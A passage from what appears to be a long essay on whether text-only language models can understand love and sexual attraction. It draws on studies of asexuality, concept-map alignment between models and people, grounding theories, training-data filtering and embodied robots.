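Young children understand sex much less well. For *Children's Concepts of How People Get Babies*, Bernstein and Cowan (1975) interviewed 60 children aged 3 to 12. The youngest often assumed that a baby had always existed somewhere and only had to be fetched, or that someone assembled it like a toy. One child, who had seen a book on the subject that apparently started with animals, explained that a duck or goose grows up a bit and turns into a baby.

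Lack of sexual experience alone doesn't explain these mistakes, because older children in the study had no more of it and gave much better answers. The older children had a better grasp of causes and of how bodies work. Adults also tell small children very little about sex, and some of what they say is evasive. The interviews were about where babies come from, so they don't test what the children understood of desire. A child might describe every step of reproduction correctly without understanding why people want to have sex.

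### Adults who do not feel the attraction

Asexual adults provide a better test, because they have heard what other adults say about sex. In *Asexuality* (2004), the psychologist Anthony Bogaert analysed a British survey of more than 18,000 people and found that about 1% said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone.

Many asexual people distinguish between kinds of attraction. They may fall in love with someone and want to live with them without wanting to have sex, or find a stranger beautiful and want nothing further. Aromantic people, who feel little or no romantic attraction, also distinguish romantic from sexual attraction, and some of them feel the latter. Most people never need to make distinctions this fine, and someone who can make them presumably has the concept of sexual attraction.

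Some people lack sexual attraction for a while without knowing it. In *Ace* (2020), the journalist Angela Chen recalls that she came across the definition of asexuality as a teenager, understood all the words, and did not think it applied to her. She found some people good-looking and wanted to be emotionally close to them, and she assumed that this was what her friends meant by attraction. It took her years to realise that they meant something else.

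Chen's case is a reason to doubt fluency as a test of understanding. She could talk about attraction with her friends, and apparently neither she nor they noticed anything wrong. A judge in an imitation game might not have noticed either. Much as Kelli did with "look", she had matched a word to the nearest thing in her own life. Kelli's raised hands showed that she meant something different by the word, but nothing in an ordinary conversation about who is hot would have shown this about Chen.

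The case also supports the view that language is enough, because Chen cleared up the misunderstanding by hearing and reading more exact descriptions of what she had been missing, not by beginning to feel it. A text-only model has been trained on such descriptions too, but it could not discover the mistake as she did, by comparing what people said with what she felt.

Asexual people also differ a good deal in what they do feel. Brotto, Knudson and colleagues (2010), in *Asexuality: A Mixed-Methods Approach*, surveyed 187 asexual people and interviewed 15 of them at length. They concluded that the common feature was a lack of sexual attraction to others. Sexual response varied widely, and the asexual men masturbated about as often as other men. Someone who has been aroused but never attracted to anyone has already felt most of what they need to imagine attraction.

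### What all these people still have

The people in these studies each lack one experience, or a few related ones, but have nearly all the others. People who have never seen red have touched hot things and wanted things they could not have. The patients who cannot feel pain can be lonely. Children who have never had a romance have usually loved a parent and been jealous of a brother or sister. That these people can understand an experience they lack is not evidence that something with no experiences at all could understand it.

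The evidence counts against the strictest version of the experience view, which holds that you must have had a particular experience to have the concept of it. Blind people understand colour, and asexual people understand attraction, too well for that. The evidence does not count against the weaker version, that a learner needs some experience of roughly the right kind. The results on animal shape and on pain give that version a little support, since people seem to do better when they have related experience to draw on.

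Collins similarly qualifies his own work, pointing out that everyone in these debates except the computer has a generalised body, including Madeleine, so comparisons among people cannot show whether such a body is needed. Collins and Evans also say that their hypothesis probably needs changing to allow for how some congenital conditions affect early brain development. An experience may matter partly because of what it does to a learner at a certain age, even if the learner could later manage without it.

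Helen Keller comes closest to having learned what love is from words. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, and she had almost no language until she was six, when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes asking Sullivan what love was. Sullivan drew her close, pointed to Keller's heart and said it was there. This puzzled Keller, who did not yet understand anything she could not touch. She smelled the violets in Sullivan's hand and asked whether love was the sweetness of flowers, then felt the sun on them both and asked whether that was love. Sullivan said no each time.

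A day or two later, Keller was threading beads in a pattern and kept making mistakes. While she was concentrating on what to do next, Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "think". Keller says she understood at once that the word named what was going on in her head, and that this was the first time she had consciously grasped an abstract idea. She then asked about love again. Sullivan compared it to clouds, which you cannot touch although you can feel the rain, and added that without love Keller would not be happy or want to play.

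Keller was writing about fifteen years later, as a well-read young woman, so her account is probably tidier than the event. But it clearly describes how words and experience can work together. The explanation that finally succeeded was a metaphor, which a model can read as easily as Keller could. But the child it worked for had felt rain, was sitting with someone she loved, and already knew what it was to want to play. Sullivan could teach her the word "think" by touching her forehead because Keller was thinking at that moment.

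## Whether patterns among words can fix what the words mean

Unlike Keller, a text-only model has no teacher who can connect a word with an experience, so it has to learn each word from how people use it with other words. Piantadosi and Hill think a concept's place among other concepts gives it much of its meaning, and they treat its link to the world as optional. But a concept of love has to be about love, and it is not obvious that its place in a pattern could ever ensure that, since something else might occupy a similar place.

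### Pairing two sets of concepts without labels

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, and anyone with access to the model can calculate the distance between two vectors. Psychologists get comparable figures from people by asking how different two things are. A table of the distances between every pair in a set of concepts is a rough map of that set. The table has six distances for four concepts and 4,950 for a hundred.

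Here is an invented table of how different people might find love, desire, jealousy and grief, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Desire | Jealousy | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Desire | | 4 | 8 |
| Jealousy | | | 7 |

Now suppose a model has four internal states, W, X, Y and Z, with the distances below, and nobody knows which state goes with which word.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
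| W | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| X | | 8 | 6 |
| Y | | | 3 |

Only one of the 24 ways to pair the four states with the four words fits the distances. The largest distance in the model is 8, between X and Y, and the largest for people is between desire and grief, so X and Y must be desire and grief in some order. The smallest distance is 3, which is between Y and Z in the model and between love and desire for people. Y and desire each appear in both pairs, so Y must be desire, which makes X grief and Z love. That leaves jealousy for W, and the other distances also match.

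You can score any pairing by subtracting each distance in one table from the corresponding distance in the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. The right pairing scores 0, and swapping love and desire gives 10.

This works because all six distances are different. Suppose instead that love is 4 away from both desire and jealousy, grief is 7 away from both, love and grief are 6 apart, and desire and jealousy are 3 apart. You could then swap desire and jealousy without changing any distance, so two of the 24 pairings would fit perfectly and the tables couldn't show which was right. Adding a fifth word such as "envy" might settle it, since envy is presumably closer to jealousy than to desire.

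Real tables never match perfectly, so researchers look for the pairing that fits best. They can't try every pairing, because the number of ways to pair even 93 items has 145 digits.

### Words and pictures

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested whether the positions of real concepts relative to one another are distinctive enough to fix what words mean. They built one map of concepts from ordinary text, another from about nine million labelled pictures and a third from about two million short sound clips. Each map placed concepts that appeared in similar contexts close together.

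They then sampled thousands of ways of pairing the words with the picture categories, from almost entirely wrong to entirely right, and checked whether the more accurate pairings also fitted better. With 10 concepts, accuracy and fit were only weakly correlated (0.16), but the correlation rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. By their measure, roughly half the wrong pairings of 10 concepts fitted better than the right one. So the patterns among a handful of words about love would do very little to fix what those words mean, but a language contains tens of thousands of words.

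Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, reduced the agreement between the maps by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, reduced it by 1.31%. By the same logic, a learner that relied on structure would be unlikely to confuse love with a violin. It could more easily confuse love with infatuation, which is the mistake people worry about, because that swap would barely reduce the agreement.

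Roads and Love already knew the correct pairing and used it to grade others, so they showed that the information exists but not that anyone could find it. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) searched for the correct pairing in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. Using vision models and language models, they averaged the vectors for many pictures of each category and, separately, the vectors for several phrases naming it. A program then looked for the best pairing using only the distances between vectors within each set.

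With ten everyday categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, most of the vision models did better than the 10% that guessing would give. The best one, which had learned from pictures without captions, reached 100% on one set of pictures. Schnaus and colleagues also had a program sort unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and then name the clusters by matching them with words. It named up to 51% of the pictures correctly, although nobody had shown it a picture with its name.

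Accuracy fell as the sets grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had chosen categories on which the vision and language models already agreed, which inflates the results. This seems to contradict Roads and Love's finding that more concepts make the right pairing stand out, but the larger sets also required finer distinctions, on which pictures and text agreed less, and were much harder to search. The program could prove it had found the best pairing only for sets of up to 40.

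Schnaus and colleagues also think the method is very unlikely to work for abstract concepts that appear only in text, such as freedom of speech. Love is somewhere in between, since a photograph can show Marta's foot on Joel's but not the eleven years.

### Whether all models are heading for the same map

Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, pictures and text are different projections of one underlying reality, and models come to represent the structure of that reality whether they learn from pictures or text. Huh and colleagues reported that models of pictures and models of text grow more alike as they get larger and more capable. If the hypothesis is right, it may matter little that a text-only model has never seen anyone kiss.

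Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they listed the pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of the listed pictures had their captions on the other list.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this measure detects only coarse agreement. In a collection of a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a wedding photograph might be the few other weddings and parties, and both models would find them. In a collection of a million, there are thousands of weddings, and each model may pick different ones. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapses as the collection grows unless the lists of neighbours grow in proportion, and that improvements in recent language models no longer bring them closer to vision models. They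 conclude that the two kinds of model have a roughly similar structure, but that there is no evidence they are converging on a single representation.

A rough outline would probably be enough to tell love from grief, but it would not distinguish Marta's teasing from contempt, which can look and sound much the same.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models converge but disputes what they converge on. The usual measures treat two models symmetrically, so they can't show whether one is moving toward the other. The paper compared 58 models using a measure that can, and found a consistent direction toward language. It interprets this, but has not proved it, as convergence on the way language organises experience and not simply on the structure of reality. If this is right, agreement between a picture model and a text model is weaker evidence that either has captured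 love itself, because both may have captured the distinctions people make when they talk about love.

### Ninety-three colours

Colour is closer to love than cats and aeroplanes are, because it involves how something appears to the person experiencing it. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and language models rate the differences between 93 colours. In the human data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness rated how different pairs of colours looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, given only the codes that computers use for colours.

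They first correlated the tables in the usual way, with the labels in place. Then they removed the labels and had a program match the colours in one table to those in the other. Guessing would get about 1% right. They also tested two standard formulas for colour. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB is meant to reflect how different two colours look.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation with labels | Colours matched without labels |
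|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The LAB formula correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet the program could match hardly any of its colours. A high correlation may mean only that blues are unlike reds in both tables. Matching without labels is a much stricter test because each shade has to be in the right place. Ideally, anyone who reports that a model's emotions "correlate with" human ones should run this test too.

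GPT-4's answers also matched those of people with typical vision far better than colour-blind people's answers did. This is compatible with Collins's finding that colour-blind people could pass as having typical vision, because the players in his game were pretending, while Kawakita and colleagues asked colour-blind people how colours looked to them.

This result is impressive, but its cause is unclear. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 did better than chance but far worse than GPT-4, and the difference could be due to the images, the size of the model or the amount of text. Kawakita and colleagues also note that they compared only the models' answers, so they can't tell whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour have the same arrangement.

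### Newman's objection

Kawakita and colleagues knew beforehand that both tables covered the same 93 colours and were meant to measure how different the colours look. A match would prove much less without that knowledge.

Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to almost no knowledge, because any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them.

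The invented table can be made true of any four things, such as a kettle, a ladder, a left shoe and the Pacific Ocean. If the kettle stands for love, the ladder for desire, the shoe for jealousy and the ocean for grief, we can say that the kettle and the ladder are 3 apart and fill in the other distances from the table. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of which things go with which, so this relation exists as soon as the four things do. A learner who knows only that four things stand in *some* relation with these distances therefore knows only that there are at least four things.

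Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language. He showed that you could reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries, adjust what the other words refer to, and leave every true sentence true. By the same method, "love" could refer to left shoes in everything anyone has written. Adding more text doesn't rule this out, because you can reinterpret the new sentences too.

The usual reply is that only real relations count, such as one thing causing another or how alike two feelings seem to people. The kettle being "3 apart" from the ladder doesn't count, because someone made that relation up to fit the numbers. David Lewis argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural things that fit how people use them.

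This preserves much of the view, but it gives up the claim that structure alone can fix meaning. The numbers in the table would be the same whether they measured likeness between feelings or miles between towns, so something outside the pattern has to determine which relation they measure. In Lewis's version, the relation is fixed by the world, because some candidates are more natural than others. Accepting this requires believing that nature ranks them.

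Lewis's version is also more likely to pick the wrong referent for "love" than for "gold" or "water". The most natural candidate for what "love" refers to might be the biological attachment between mates and between parents and young. If the word referred to that, love of work wouldn't be love, although the people in Fehr and Russell's studies counted it as one kind of love.

If causal relations are what matter, a learner's representation of love has to be connected to actual love in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen defend one such connection, inherited reference. A left shoe is then no longer a serious candidate for what the representation refers to, because left shoes did not cause people to write about love.

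### What a learner can recover from true statements

A learner could know which relation matters and still lack the evidence to work out the whole pattern. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied this mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, responding to Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could not work out what a programming language means from code alone. One reply is that code often contains tests, in which a programmer asserts that two expressions have the same value. People also tend to say true things, so ordinary text contains similar assertions. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions refer to the same cat.

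Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner much more information than any text would. It can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get a true answer. It must use these answers to form a representation of each expression. A separate procedure must then be able to tell from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

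The learner can succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is like this, since 2 + 6 is always 8. To represent 2 + 6, the learner goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, querying whether each equals 2 + 6, until it finds one that does. It uses that string's position in the order as the representation. Any other expression equal to 8 leads to the same string, so equal expressions always get the same representation. The learner has then recovered which expressions are equal but not what any of them stands for, and Merrill and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

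*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained models only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, and the models could consistently evaluate and compare those expressions.

The learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a secret number, M, which may be infinite. Each program in these languages checks whether some ordinary number is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is "true" each time. M could be infinite, so that the answer is always "true", or it could be 1,001, so that the answer for 1,001 is "false". If the learner asks about larger numbers and the answer is still "true", M could be a larger finite number. Since the learner has to stop asking at some point, it can't know whether "less than M"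 always means the same as "true".

Anyone who knew M could run these programs, so Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. If the numbers had an upper limit, the learner could find M quickly without being given it, by repeatedly asking about the number halfway along the remaining range.

Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder to learn. What people say to those they love isn't strongly transparent, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. "I'm tired" means one thing in the car and another after a double shift, and "I love you" can be a promise or an apology.

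But their standard requires the learner to be right in every possible context, and people don't meet it either. Nobody's experience covers every case of love, so two people could agree about every couple they have ever met and disagree about the next one. The result is a good reason not to claim that enough text must reveal everything, but it gives us little reason to think that a body would reveal the rest.

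### How a vector could be about love

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's vectors could be about anything in the world without people to interpret them. Harnad's learner keeps going from one symbol to another in a dictionary, and a language model seems to go round a "carousel of numbers" in the same way.

The question is difficult partly because researchers use "grounding" for at least five things. Referential grounding connects a representation with what it represents, such as the word "Paris" with the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation with the thinker's own sights, sounds and movements. Relational grounding connects a word with other words, which is roughly what a table of distances records. Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, as when Marta asks Joel what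 he meant by "fine". Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only connects two representations, and doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

That argument is convincing about dogs but weaker about feelings. A dog is outside the thinker, and the image only represents it. But someone who connects the word "arousal" with their own arousal has connected it with the thing itself. A person who has felt desire can therefore connect the word directly to what it refers to, while a text-only model would need another way to make that connection.

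In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such a route, using Dretske and Millikan's theory of function. They argue that further training can give a state in a chatbot the right function if the training preserves that state because the information it carries about the world makes answers more accurate. A chatbot gets its information about love only through people's writing, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly.

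They add more tentatively that predicting text might sometimes be enough without the further training. Researchers have found that models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that encode the positions of the pieces, and that changing these states changes the moves they predict. However, an unrecorded position can usually be worked out from the moves because board games have strict rules, which people in love don't follow.

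On this account, a language model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for its words to have meaning, and having one isn't enough. Connecting the model to a robot doesn't help give its words meaning if a separate system controls all the movement. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think it matters that some newer robots learn from seeing, acting and succeeding together, because training then keeps states that help the robot act.

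Many people reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but says the problem is still unsolved. One reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, yet a thermometer understands nothing. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that models understand anything or have minds. Another reader imagined a chess game in which the white pieces end up in a heart shape, and wondered whether a model given only the list of moves would guess that the players were likely to marry. He admitted that this would mainly test abstraction, but it still illustrates how a model could track every piece and miss what the game was about.

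Their account answers Newman's objection, because the history of a state connects it with love and not with left shoes. But it leaves open whether the state corresponds to the *human* concept of love. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models divide the world in ways that are partly or wholly alien to us. For example, a model might have a single state for whatever makes people write at length about somebody who isn't there, which would cover love, grief and being a fan of a pop star.

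Comparing tables of distances would be a good way to find out. Researchers could make one table for a few hundred human feelings and relationships and another for a model's states, then remove the labels and have a program match the two, as Kawakita and colleagues did with colours. If the program paired love with one of the model's states, and if changing that state changed what the model wrote about love, that would be strong evidence that the state corresponds to our concept of love and not to infatuation or fandom.

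Getting the relations among emotion words right would not be evidence that the model feels anything. Locke wondered whether a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would use the same color words, so neither would ever find out. A table of emotions likewise records how much longing differs from grief, and someone could fill it in without having felt either.

When two people's tables match, that is at least some reason to think they feel alike, because each answered from their own feelings. A language model answers from what people have written about their feelings, so its table could match a person's whether or not it feels anything.

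## What observation leaves out, and what a body would add

Suppose a chatbot gives couples good advice about jealousy and bad advice about sex. It may have read too few accurate accounts of sex, or it may lack something that only a body could provide. Better accounts would help with the first problem but not the second.

### What the records leave out

People rarely write down what their readers already know, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words in a huge collection of web text and found "murdered" far more often than "blinked". A program that used such counts to estimate how often things happen would conclude that people kill one another more often than they blink.

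Colour shows how this affects a language model. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with the colours mentioned alongside those objects in text. The text was an inaccurate guide, probably because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green. The language models matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. Models also trained on pictures did better.

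Those models are old, and any current chatbot correctly identifies bananas as yellow. A model trained on enough text learns an obvious fact even if people state it only now and then. Reporting bias remains a problem only for facts that hardly anyone ever states.

Gaps in what people write down are probably a smaller problem for learning about love than they seem. Most writing about couples covers how they met, what they fought about and how the relationship ended, and rarely mentions routines such as one partner filling the kettle for two. But people who have lost a partner do write about those routines, so a model that has read a few thousand memoirs by widows and widowers has read a lot about ordinary evenings.

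Sex is harder to learn about from records because it is private, and most people who describe it have a particular reason to. Pornography tends to leave out the hesitation and the awkward talk. Novelists usually include a sex scene because it changes something between the characters. Advice columnists hear from people for whom something has gone wrong. If Marta and Joel have sex that night and it is friendly, a bit sleepy and over in twenty minutes, probably nobody will write it down. A model can learn from surveys how often couples have sex, but not much about what such an evening is like.

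### What developers take out

Developers then remove some of what people did write. One of the best-studied cases is C4, a large collection of web text whose makers deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude phrases, included the word "sex".

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined 100,000 of the deleted pages. They used a program to sort the pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics.

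The list also removed writing about love. Dodge and colleagues checked pages mentioning various identities and found that those mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read a sample of the removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex couples dating or marrying. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English, but only 6.2% of pages in the English that the researchers' software associated with white Americans, so it affected whose relationships appeared in a model's training data.

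A list of words can't detect innuendo. C4's word filter would have kept the conversation in the car, where "tired" is an invitation, and removed a clinic's leaflet about pain during sex.

Some later developers have tried to avoid this. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks only a page's web address, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains. Its makers chose this method partly because word lists had removed so much legal and medical writing. A filter like this would probably keep the leaflet and remove a lot of pornography, which seems a good trade for a model that is supposed to learn what sex is usually like. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more flexible method. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and each topic into 20 levels of quality, so that they could adjust how much of each to use.

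Most developers say much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that Google filtered pornographic content out of the training data "on a case-by-case basis". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says only that data preparation may include such filtering. Neither says how much Google removed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to disclose their filters. Reports on ten of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention a filter for harmful content.

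This secrecy makes it hard to blame a model's mistakes about sex on its lack of a body, because outsiders don't know what text it was trained on. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that models were worse at identifying toxic text when it had been filtered out of their training data. A model trained on little text about sex might likewise be worse at telling an invitation from a threat.

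### What a model knows and what it will say

Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Google DeepMind's safety policies are meant to prevent sexually explicit content, among other things, and the company separately measures how often the model refuses without good reason. Many chatbots also have guardrails, separate models that check the user's messages and the chatbot's answers.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails and four filters, including a list of sexual words that C4's makers had used. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately well with this list about which sentences to flag, although guardrails are supposed to take account of context. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. There were only two judges, and the researchers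 had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But one sentence the students would have kept was simply a comment on how audiences of the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing about sexual gratification.

A chatbot that won't explain why a couple have stopped having sex may still know the likely reasons. An outright refusal is easy to notice, but a model can also avoid a subject without refusing. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model that its developers had steered away from sexual content. When they asked it to continue a sentence beginning "The explicit sexual content showed", it wrote about camera configurations. The unsteered model stayed on the subject, and the two answers got the same score for writing quality. Anyone marking a test of sexual knowledge could easily mistake the steered model's answer for ignorance.

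Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing a model before its developers train it to refuse, or by asking it to choose between answers instead of writing one. If the unrestricted model still does badly, missing data or the missing body becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Watching and acting

Live footage would fill some of the gaps in the written record, because it would include ordinary moments that writers leave out, such as someone putting the kettle on. But a system that only watches can have trouble telling what causes what.

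In a hypothetical group of 100 couples, 50 are happy and 50 are unhappy. Of the happy couples, 80% hold hands and 90% will still be together in five years. Of the unhappy couples, 20% hold hands and 40% will still be together. Holding hands makes no difference by itself. Fifty couples hold hands, 40 happy and 10 unhappy, and 40 of these 50 stay together. Of the 50 who don't hold hands, 25 stay together. Someone who couldn't see which couples were happy would find that 80% of those who hold hands stay together and only 50% of the others do, and might conclude that holding hands keeps people together.

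An experiment would settle it. If you chose couples at random and persuaded half to hold hands and half not to, the results would depend on the actual cause.

| What is really going on | Couples who choose to hold hands | Couples who choose not to | Couples persuaded to hold hands | Couples persuaded not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness leads to both | 80% stay together | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Holding hands keeps couples together | 80% stay together | 50% | 80% | 50% |

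The figures for couples who chose for themselves are the same in both rows, so watching more such couples would not help tell the rows apart. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued on similar grounds that a system that only fits patterns in its data cannot reason about actions, however well it fits those patterns.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues accept that observation alone reveals only correlations. They ask whether a system could learn from records *how to find out* what causes what, and then apply that method itself.

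Researchers trained a program to imitate an expert at a game. Each round had five quantities, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert changed each quantity in turn to see what else moved, then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. The program learned only from records of the expert's moves, in which D never affected E. In the test, the program made its own moves in rounds where D had a large effect on E. It still came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than choices based on correlations would have. But it needed to run its own experiments during the test to do this.

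Explanations also helped. In another experiment, the object that earned a reward had an unusual shape, colour and texture all at once, so it was impossible to tell from the records which of these mattered. Programs that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when these unusual features later appeared on different objects. The researchers also tested an ordinary language model, trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could test for a feature that had not mattered in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

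Lampinen and colleagues point out that a scientific paper still reports an experiment to someone who only reads it. Ordinary writing about love is full of informal experiments. For example, a woman stops being the first to text a man to see whether he notices. He doesn't, and three friends tell her what that means. A text-only model was trained on many such accounts, including people's explanations of the results.

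But the friends are often wrong, and people rarely experiment at random. Joel tells a gentler version of the airport story when Marta already looks cross, so someone watching might conclude that the gentler version annoys her. The experiments also had no feedback loops, whereas Joel's teasing affects Marta's mood and her mood affects how he teases. Lampinen and colleagues themselves say that people and animals often learn much better by acting than by watching.

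Some of this acting does not need a body. A chatbot can ask Joel what happened at dinner, suggest that he apologise, and learn the next day how it went. Developers also use people's reactions to a model's answers to train it, which provides some of the corrective feedback that Harnad thinks a learner needs. But a chatbot cannot put a hand on Marta's shoulder and feel her relax or pull away.

### What a camera adds

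A camera can at least record the kinds of scene in which children learn words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and about two years. They trained a model to match what people said around the child with what the camera recorded at that moment. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

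This shows that a system can connect some words with things without doing or wanting anything itself. But the child turned toward whatever interested it and picked things up, and the model learned from the resulting footage, much as the program in Lampinen's experiments learned from an expert. The camera also faced outward, so it could record a parent bending down with open arms but not what it was like to be picked up. Although that feeling hardly matters for learning the word "ball", it is a good deal of what most people first learn about love.

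More pictures also help a model mainly with what can be seen. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on images matched people's ratings of words better on questions about vision.

People also tell how others feel by looking at their bodies. Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, cite research in which people struggled to tell from a face alone whether someone's feeling was good or bad, but could tell from the body. To test whether models that take in pictures can use the body this way, Saim, Duong and colleagues covered the faces of people in photographs and asked the models to name the emotion.

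One of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 30.6 out of 100 on ordinary photographs of people in natural settings, but only 16.9 when the faces were covered. When instructed to describe the visible parts of the body and what the person might be feeling inside, it scored 34.5 on the ordinary photographs and 31.5 on the covered ones. More detailed instructions therefore removed most of the drop from covering faces, without giving the model a body. The model is now more than a year old, and its successors may not need such detailed instructions.

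The model could choose from happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, along with "neutral", but not love or desire. In one example, it described a photograph of a snowboarder in mid-jump and mentioned a pounding heart. A photograph doesn't show a heartbeat, so the model must have taken that detail from what people have said about such moments.

### What a robot adds

Kennington argues that much of what a thing means to people is what they can do with it; a chair, for example, means you can rest after a long walk. He grants that language models learn such uses from text, but doubts that chairs mean anything to them. He also thinks children may need to explore the world before they can learn to speak, and describes work by Oudeyer and colleagues on a robot that seeks out unfamiliar situations.

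Robots can also use their own movements to learn words for things nobody can point at. In *The grounding of higher order concepts in action and language*, Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi (2012) first taught a model of the humanoid robot iCub words for simple actions, such as grasping and releasing. The model then learned more general words as combinations of these actions, the way Harnad's child learned "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

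Someone could try to teach a robot "comfort" this way, as going up to a person, holding them and staying there. The robot would then connect the word with its own movements, which a text-only model doesn't do. But it would comfort anybody on command, including someone who wanted to be left alone. When Joel comforts Marta, he is trying to make her feel better, and he stops if it isn't working. A robot could also learn to notice when it isn't working, though it might still not care whether she felt better.

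Turing thought that even a robot that roamed the countryside would have no contact with food, sex or sport. Sport has proved the easiest of these, since robots can now play table tennis against people. A robot can also pick up food and analyse what is in it, but it never gets hungry. Companies sell sex robots, so a machine can be physically involved in sex, but an object can be involved in that way without wanting anything. If contact with sex includes wanting it, Turing was right that cameras and wheels would not provide that contact.

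### What touch and inner sensation add

Human skin has slow nerve fibres that respond best to gentle stroking. *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (Löken et al., 2009) found that these fibres fire most at the speeds people find most pleasant, roughly one to ten centimetres a second. Engineers could give a robot artificial skin that measures the speed of a stroke, and it could learn which speeds people like. The robot would still not enjoy being stroked. People's enjoyment also depends on who is stroking them, and most would dislike a stranger on a train stroking their arm, even at the ideal speed.

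Much of what people feel when they love someone is inside the body, where others can't observe it. In *Body maps of loves*, Rinne and colleagues (2023) asked several hundred people to colour in an outline of a body to show where they felt each of 27 kinds of love, including romantic love, love for one's children, love for strangers and love of wisdom. Participants felt love in close relationships most strongly, and over more of the body. They felt love for strangers and love of wisdom more weakly, and mainly in the head.

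If these reports are accurate, having no body matters least for love of wisdom and most for romantic love, sexual love and love for one's children. But some people may have coloured the chest because they have always heard that love is in the heart. A text-only model has read the same thing and could probably produce a similar map, so the maps would be a poor way to test whether it was missing anything.

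Cameras, wheels and artificial skin provide none of these inner sensations. Many robots do have internal sensors that measure battery charge and motor temperature, but it is harder to say whether a low battery is ever *bad* for the robot.

### Having something to lose

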